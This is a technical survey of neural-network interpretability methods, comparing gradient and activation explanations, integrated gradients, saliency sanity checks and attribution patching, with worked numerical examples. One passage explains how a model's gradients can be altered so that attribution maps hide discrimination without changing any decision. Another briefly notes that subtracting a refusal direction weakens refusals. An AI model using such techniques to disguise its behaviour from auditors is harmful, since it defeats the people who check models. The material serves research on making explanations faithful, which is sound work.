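# Gradient-based and activation-based explanations of model internals, and when they disagree

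## What gradients and activations each measure

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. They can record every number the network computes along the way, and calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in any of those numbers. Activation-based explanations use the recorded values. A typical one trains a small classifier to tell from a language model's internal state whether the input sentence is positive or negative. Gradient-based explanations use the calculated sensitivities. The most familiar example is a heat map showing which pixels an image classifier's output is most sensitive to. Researchers use both methods to find the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour, but the two often identify different parts.

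### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately and whose hidden units are its neurons. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds an output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

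$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and each later term is what one block added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) A final matrix converts the last total into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function turns them into probabilities for the next token. Since the conversion is linear, the logits are themselves a sum with one term per component, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sum is less of an explanation than it looks. A component's term covers only its direct contribution, and a head in an early layer also changes what every later layer reads.

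An activation $h$ is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Its individual entries are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many methods therefore look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Either of these claims can hold without the other. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and several studies have found representations that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

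### Two questions about the same numbers

Activation-based methods ask what is present: what the internal numbers contain, or what they vary with across many inputs. Gradient-based methods ask what would change if this changed. They need a chosen output score, such as the logit of one answer or the difference between the logits of two. Write $F$ for the part of the network that leads from an activation $h$ to that score. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists, for each number in $h$, the rate at which the score changes per small change in that number. For a small change $\Delta$,

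$$F(h + \Delta) \approx F(h) + \nabla F(h)^\top \Delta.$$

Linearization replaces the real network on the left with the straight-line function on the right. It takes little compute because a single backward pass, the same procedure used to compute derivatives in training, gives the derivative of the score with respect to every internal number.

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a vector, such as the residual stream ten layers later. The derivatives then form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the rate at which the $p$-th number of the later vector changes with the $q$-th number of the earlier one. A gradient is the special case in which the later quantity is a single score, so the matrix has one row.

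Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, describe internal features as both representations of the input and actions on the output. They added random vectors to activations in language models and found only a weak correlation between the length of the added vector and the resulting change in prediction error. The effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The gradient estimate tracked the real effect better than the vector's length did, particularly in later layers and for smaller perturbations. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Their usual training objective penalizes the size of the reconstruction error, so they can miss a feature that takes small values but has a large effect on the output.

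Researchers can also combine the two kinds of measurement. They can fit a linear classifier to activations, take the direction $u$ along which it separates positive from negative sentences, and compute $\nabla F(h)^\top u$, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along $u$.

### Three units, three rankings

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of three internal units, A, B and C, with weights 0, 5 and 1. These weights are the gradients of the output with respect to the units. On some input, the units' activations are 3, 0.1 and 1, so the output is 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

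| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Output after zeroing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ranking the units by activation puts A first. Ranking them by gradient reverses the order, with B first. Ranking them by the product of the two puts C first, and the product exactly matches the drop in output when each unit is set to zero, which is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

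A unit's importance depends on which change to the unit we consider, so neither the product nor the gradient is the correct score in general. Adding 1 to each unit in turn raises the output by 0, 5 and 1, which matches the gradient's ranking. Suppose we instead replace each unit with its average over many inputs, and those averages are 3, 1 and 1. A and C are already at their averages, so replacing them changes nothing, while moving B from 0.1 to 1 raises the output by 4.5. C, which the product ranks as most important, has no effect under this change, even though the network is the same.

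Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction between local attribution, which measures the effect of a small change around the present input, and global attribution, which measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline such as zero. In their example, an investor puts 100,000 dollars in a venture that pays back 1.05 dollars per dollar and 1,000 dollars in one that pays back 10. An additional dollar would return far more in the second venture, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

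Real networks are not linear, so the product of a unit's gradient and activation only estimates the effect of zeroing that unit. If the output of the same three units is capped at 1, the weighted sum is still 1.5, but small changes to the units no longer change the output. All three gradients are therefore 0, and so are the products. Yet zeroing C lowers the sum to 0.5 and the output from 1 to 0.5, an effect that the gradients do not reflect.

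The source of the error is easy to state exactly. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of zeroing one feature as

$$F(x) - F(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\left(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\right) d\alpha,$$

which is the feature's value times its average gradient as it shrinks to zero with everything else fixed. In the capped example the gradient for C is 0 while C falls from 1 to 0.5, and 1 for the rest of the way. The average is 0.5, which gives the right answer. Activation times gradient uses the slope at the starting point in place of that average. They also prove a more general result about five attribution scores, among them activation times gradient for input features and the direct effect of zeroing one feature. Only when the model behaves linearly do the scores for every subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset, and in that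 case all five scores coincide.

### Interventions

To check a score, researchers usually intervene. They change something inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the outputs.

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the researcher saves the output of an MLP block while the model processes "Paris is in" and inserts it into a run on "Rome is in", and the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". With $M$ for the output score and $\tilde{h}$ for the substitute activation, the effect is

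$$s(x) = M(f(x)) - M\left(f(x_{[h \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\right).$$

Putting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation, while putting the normal activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. If two components carry the same information, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

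Ablation removes a component or feature by setting it to zero or to an average value. To change behaviour, steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. A common choice of $v$ is the difference between the mean activation on prompts a model refuses and the mean on prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

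In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe all of these interventions as edits that take an activation $H$ to $H + \Delta(H)$, with a first-order effect, averaged over prompts, of $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)]$. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, while the edit in zero-ablation depends on the prompt, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The formula does not apply to a correlation or a classifier's accuracy, because neither involves an edit, and Guo and colleagues show that such statistics do not in general determine what an edit would do. Interventions are still the usual standard of comparison, but an imperfect one, since a substituted value may put later layers into states that ordinary text never produces.

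### Encoded, usable, used

Unit A in the example might perfectly track a property of the input, such as the language of the text. A classifier trained on the unit's activations would then identify the language with 100% accuracy, even though the model's output does not depend on the unit.

Researchers in several fields have run into this problem with the word "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things that people may mean when they say that a system represents something: an internal state carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages could process, and it has a causal role. Three properties matter most for disputes about activations and gradients. A network encodes information about a fact if its activations vary with that fact. It uses the information on a given input if its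 output on that input depends on the information. It could use the information if the format is accessible, whether or not anything downstream does use it. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry the identity of an object, but a simple linear readout can extract it only after much further processing.

"Could use" applies to A and B for different reasons. A has no connection to the output, but another read-out with a non-zero weight on A could use it. B has a strong connection to the output but carries almost no signal. Good accuracy from a linear classifier is evidence that information is encoded in an accessible form, while a gradient is evidence about the connection at one input. Neither alone shows how much the information contributes to the output.

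The gap between encoding and use also appears outside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorized it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports an unusually clear case in networks that learn to predict the next state of a physical system. A linear map recovered the system's energy from the activations almost perfectly, but setting the decoded energy to another realistic value changed the next-state prediction no more than a matched change in a random direction did. Presumably a model that receives the full current state can predict the next one without using the energy.

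In a large language model, information may be easiest to read at a layer far from where it has an effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, using personas at four levels of expertise that never stated their credentials. Classifiers trained on the activations identified the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy (chance was 25%), and were near chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations at various layers. On a scale where 1 means that the change reaches the last layer in full, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

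Those two numbers need careful interpretation. The effect of a patch close to the final layer has fewer layers left in which to fade, so the experiment's design causes part of the rise. The final-layer measurement also relies on a classifier, for an attribute that classifiers could barely detect by mid-network. The model's output is better evidence. Late patches changed about one in three of its five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. The experiment used one model and a small synthetic corpus, but it is enough to show that the layer where an attribute is easiest to read can be a poor place to intervene.

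Steering along a classifier's own direction directly tests the assumption that a direction used to read a feature from activations can also be used to change the model's behavior. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) added such a direction to the activations of models of several sizes, at successive stages of training, and found that representations become readable before they become causal. Where the edit had no effect, increasing its strength did not produce one.

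Activations can also affect a model's answer even when classifiers decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count from the positions that correspond to objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object positions flipped the answer, although classifiers recovered little of the count there. The patching result shows that those middle-layer activations matter, but not whether they hold the count in a form the classifiers could not read or an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

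## Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Gradient methods can score a network's inputs, such as pixels in an image classifier or tokens in a language model, just as they score its internal units. Tokens are discrete, so researchers take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the network. They then combine the resulting values into one score per token.

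The saliency map, the simplest explanation of this kind, shows $\partial F/\partial x_i$ for every input feature $i$, often as an absolute value, where $F$ is the chosen output score and $x$ is the input. Gradient times input shows $x_i \, \partial F/\partial x_i$ instead, the same product as activation times gradient in the three-unit example. Both scores fail where the output is flat, as in the capped version of that example.

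### Saturation, worked through

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the failure with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

At $x = 0$ the ReLU outputs 1, so $f$ is 0. As $x$ grows, $f$ rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at $x = 1$. From there on the ReLU outputs 0 and $f$ stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Both scores make the input look irrelevant, although changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

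Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, which gives

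$$\text{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0 \, d\alpha\right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

exactly the amount by which $f$ rose. The formula resembles the one for zeroing a single feature, except that here all the features move from baseline to input together.

The match between the score and the rise in $f$ is an instance of a general property, completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

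By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the line is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which requires one gradient computation. For the example above, a plain sum gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

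The method has helped find real faults. It showed that a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, it gave identical scores to several atoms with different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the architecture.

### The baseline and the path

Completeness fixes the total attribution relative to a baseline, but someone has to choose the baseline. In the ReLU example, a baseline of 0.5 gives the input a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives it 0. Each score is the correct difference between $f(2)$ and the output at its baseline.

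Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the input image has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its score is 0 even if the classifier relies on that pixel being dark.

A baseline of zero can also represent different images in different encodings. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that make the same predictions about handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the other with values from −1 (black) to 0 (white). Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline each gave different maps for the two networks. Plain gradients gave the same map for both, as did integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline.

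Choosing a baseline is harder for text. The usual choice is a vector of zeros for each embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues concede is not a valid input to a text network. The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem. The point halfway between the embedding of "cat" and a vector of zeros generally corresponds to no word, whereas the point halfway between a photograph and a black image is a dim photograph. Integrated gradients still gives the gradient at such a point as much weight as the gradient at the real sentence. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternative baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. It also describes a 2024 variant that follows a curved path closer to the embeddings of real words. Researchers who apply integrated gradients to internal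 components also have to choose a baseline and a path.

Different paths between the same endpoints give the same total but can divide it differently among the inputs. Suppose $F$ is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line, the first input is smaller throughout, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Changing one input at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

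The argument for the straight line is that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. However, this is true only among methods that follow a single path, and averaging over several paths can satisfy the same conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that the axiomatic arguments for integrated gradients in general depend on a prior choice about which kinds of attribution to consider.

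### Tests with random weights

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test methods without altering the image. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map.

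The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The largest network tested was Inception v3, an image classifier, which was randomized in 17 stages. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compares its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

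Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU and produces cleaner pictures, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained network.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the test image was still visible after many more layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. This is because both methods multiply by the input, which preserves the bird's outline even when the gradient is random.

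Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that, on images, methods that leave backpropagation unmodified respond to random weights. But the task itself can cause a method to fail. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks on which the two networks should respond differently. One used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

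A method can also pass a randomization test for bad reasons. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because noise before randomization does not resemble noise after it. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy too. Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. In a different test, they covered parts of each image with a blurred copy, in an order set by the map, and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

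That test also has a weakness, because partly blurred images are unlike the training data. Bau Lab describes a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that addresses this by deleting the highest-scoring features from the training data and retraining the network from scratch. Many popular methods did no better than choosing the features at random. The weight test is still a reasonable way to reject something like an edge detector, but it cannot rank the methods that pass.

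Activation-based explanations have a similar problem with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described what each feature responds to, then used the description to judge which tokens activate it. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for random weights as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

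A good description therefore shows that a feature follows some pattern in the text, but an untrained network can preserve such patterns too. However, features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

### Why training does not pin gradients down

Ordinary training rewards a network for its outputs on the training examples and places no direct constraint on its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a simple demonstration. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i$ of a classifier does not affect the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them:

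$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding any differentiable function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied such a change to VGG19, an image classifier. The heat map for the logit then highlighted the upper left corner of the image instead of the soccer ball, while the heat map for the probability stayed the same. Explaining the difference between two logits also avoids the problem, because $g$ cancels.

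Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of ordinary classifiers show recognizable objects because the logits also act as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. When they trained a classifier to improve that implicit model, its gradient maps became clearer and more informative, but its accuracy on a 100-class image dataset fell from 78% to 72%. The clarity of a map may therefore depend partly on what the network has learned about images in general, as well as on how it tells classes apart.

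Even when a score avoids the softmax problem, its gradients can change greatly without changing the model's decisions on real inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that decides on loans with a linear score. The score gives a weight of 0.9 to gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 to income, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds taxes paid as a third feature, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes equals 0, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The table shows the result for a woman with an income of 1 on the bank's scale.

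| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | |
| Gradient, original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Gradient × input, original | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Gradient, altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | |
| Gradient × input, altered | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features. Integrated gradients does not help, because for a linear score with a baseline of zero it equals gradient times input, and completeness holds in both versions. The gradient for income describes how the score would change if income rose while taxes stayed the same, which never happens to a real applicant. So the altered gradient, though accurate for that case, is badly misleading about how the bank treats women.

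Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose realistic inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional space. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but whose gradients can take any value in the $D - d$ directions that lead off it. After suitable scaling, the mean squared difference between the new gradient map and any chosen target is at most $d/D$, which is tiny for images because they have far more pixels than realistic ways to vary. The proof covers gradients and gradient times input, and experiments extended the result to integrated gradients. In those experiments, they trained image classifiers to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. The similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

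To fix this, they keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface containing the data. In the loan example, this gives roughly 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes in both versions, so the discrimination is visible again. For images, the method requires estimating the surface first, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for a dataset of small images.

These classifiers were built to mislead, but Anders and colleagues argue that even in an ordinary network, gradients in directions that lead away from the data are essentially random, because training does not determine them. Their projected maps were considerably less noisy, as we would expect if they are right.

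Image classifiers trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes have gradients that look more like recognizable objects. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that, for very small random noise, a network's gradients lie along the data manifold to exactly the extent that its output is insensitive to changes off the manifold. They found this insensitivity in the robustly trained classifiers. Beyond some point, more robustness reduces accuracy.

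In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas extends the argument to internal features. Suppose one layer computes an activation $h$ and the next multiplies it by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. But a concept that one neuron encoded may now be spread over hundreds. A retrained linear classifier could still find it, though a more complicated invertible transformation could prevent even that.

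Gradients with respect to $h$ also change under this rewriting, so both gradient-based and activation-based explanations of the network's internals depend on how the network is written. Gradients with respect to the input do not change, because two networks that give the same output for every possible input have the same input gradients.

Internals may be less arbitrary in practice, for two reasons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage concepts to line up with neurons, and the linear representation hypothesis would rule out the more complicated transformations. Srinivas considers this structure accidental and would rather train networks to have interpretable internals. The objection is weaker for someone studying one particular network, because its fixed weights determine its activations and gradients, even though its behaviour alone does not.

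### Input attribution in language models

Huang and Chan (2026) tested input attribution on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They used five datasets covering sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. They randomly blanked out word embeddings, with probabilities that depended on the attribution scores, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the scores are good, keeping the high-scoring words should preserve the output (sufficiency), and removing them should change it (comprehensiveness).

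An earlier version of this test favoured methods with high average scores, because they kept more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words and the gradient methods about 20. Random scores then did better on sufficiency, at 0.132, than saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which were all below 0.09. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

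After the correction, all three gradient methods beat random scores on sufficiency, averaging about 0.50 against 0.43 across the datasets for one model and about 0.46 against 0.37 for the other. The results for comprehensiveness were much weaker. For one of the models, random scores reached 0.499, the same as integrated gradients and slightly higher than gradient times input (0.493) and saliency (0.490). On SST2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, random scores beat all three methods in both models.

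Most methods outperformed random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods misranked the most important words. Blanked embeddings are also unusual inputs for a language model, which may account for some of the measured change. Integrated gradients did not consistently outperform gradient times input, but Huang and Chan used 16 points along the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for most networks.

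## Attribution patching and the size of its errors

Scores for the words of a prompt don't show which attention heads and neurons turn those words into an answer. Activation patching can show this, but it needs a separate run of the network for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

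Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, derives it by treating the network as linear around one of the two runs. Let $h$ be a component's activation in the run that the patch alters, $\tilde{h}$ its activation in the other run, and $\delta = \tilde{h} - h$ the difference. The true effect of the patch on the output score $F$ is $F(h + \delta) - F(h)$. Linearization replaces this with

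$$\nabla F(h)^\top \delta = \nabla F(h)^\top (\tilde{h} - h),$$

the gradient times the activation difference. When $\tilde{h}$ is zero, this is the activation-times-gradient score from the three-unit example with the opposite sign.

A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives every $h$ and $\tilde{h}$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. Patching each of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda puts the speedup at 30,000 times. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, but the layer's real effect often differs from the sum of its heads' real effects, because one head can make up for the loss of another.

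Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on indirect object identification (IOI), a common test case in interpretability. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were close to the measured effects for attention heads and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. We would expect roughly this from a linear approximation, since replacing the whole residual stream is a large change.

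*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a less favourable comparison for edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Estimated and measured effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53. The low slope mostly reflects scatter, rather than estimates that were about twice too large. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and an $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the two spreads must be about equal.

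### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, components with a large true effect but a small estimate. False positives matter less, because a researcher who patches only the components with the highest estimates can discard any that turn out to have little effect, but will never test the ones with small estimates.

Many of the false negatives were in the inputs to attention. For each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can read. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid,

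$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ measures how far that position's score exceeds the others. The curve is steep around 0 and nearly flat beyond 5 or so in either direction.

Suppose the output is this attention weight, and a patch moves $z$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching gives 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.015, about 3% of the true effect. Adding the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the squared change, contributes −0.044 and brings the total to −0.059, which is still far too small.

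In the other direction, patching from 0 to 6, the estimate is too large. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. This is three times the true effect of 0.498, and an attention weight can never change by more than 1. The second derivative at 0 is zero because the sigmoid switches there from curving upwards to curving downwards. Adding the second-order term therefore doesn't change the estimate, and checking the curvature at the starting point doesn't reveal the error.

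| Patch | True change | First-order estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 |
| From 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

To avoid saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k\right) \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k},$$

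where $A_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$. In the sigmoid example this gives −0.498, the right answer. The extra cost for all queries and keys is less than two forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, this change removed most of the false negatives among the attention components.

### Effects that cancel

A component's direct effect on the output can largely cancel its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating one of them can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

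Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. The component's score is no longer near zero, which is the important change. Its match with the true effect here is a coincidence.

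The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as we would expect if indirect effects cancelled most of it, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

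AtP\* is attribution patching with both changes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the alternatives, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and AtP\* generally needed fewer still. These tests measure how well each method ranks components, so they do not show how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

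### Changing the gradient

Both sigmoid estimates fail because each uses the slope at only one end of the path. The average slope along the path would give the exact effect, as in the formula for zeroing a single feature. But each point on the path needs a separate forward and backward pass, so computing this average separately for every component takes more computation than patching them all.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce the computation by changing all the activations at once. They start from edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Their version, EAP-IG, adds the averaging step of integrated gradients. It blends the word embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradients for each blend, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference in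 activation. Five blends were enough in practice.

The averaging also makes it possible to use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. In the unaltered run this divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by the circuits they produced. A circuit is a subset of edges meant to account for a behaviour, and it is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when all the other edges carry activations from the altered prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. EAP-IG also scores higher than EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods.

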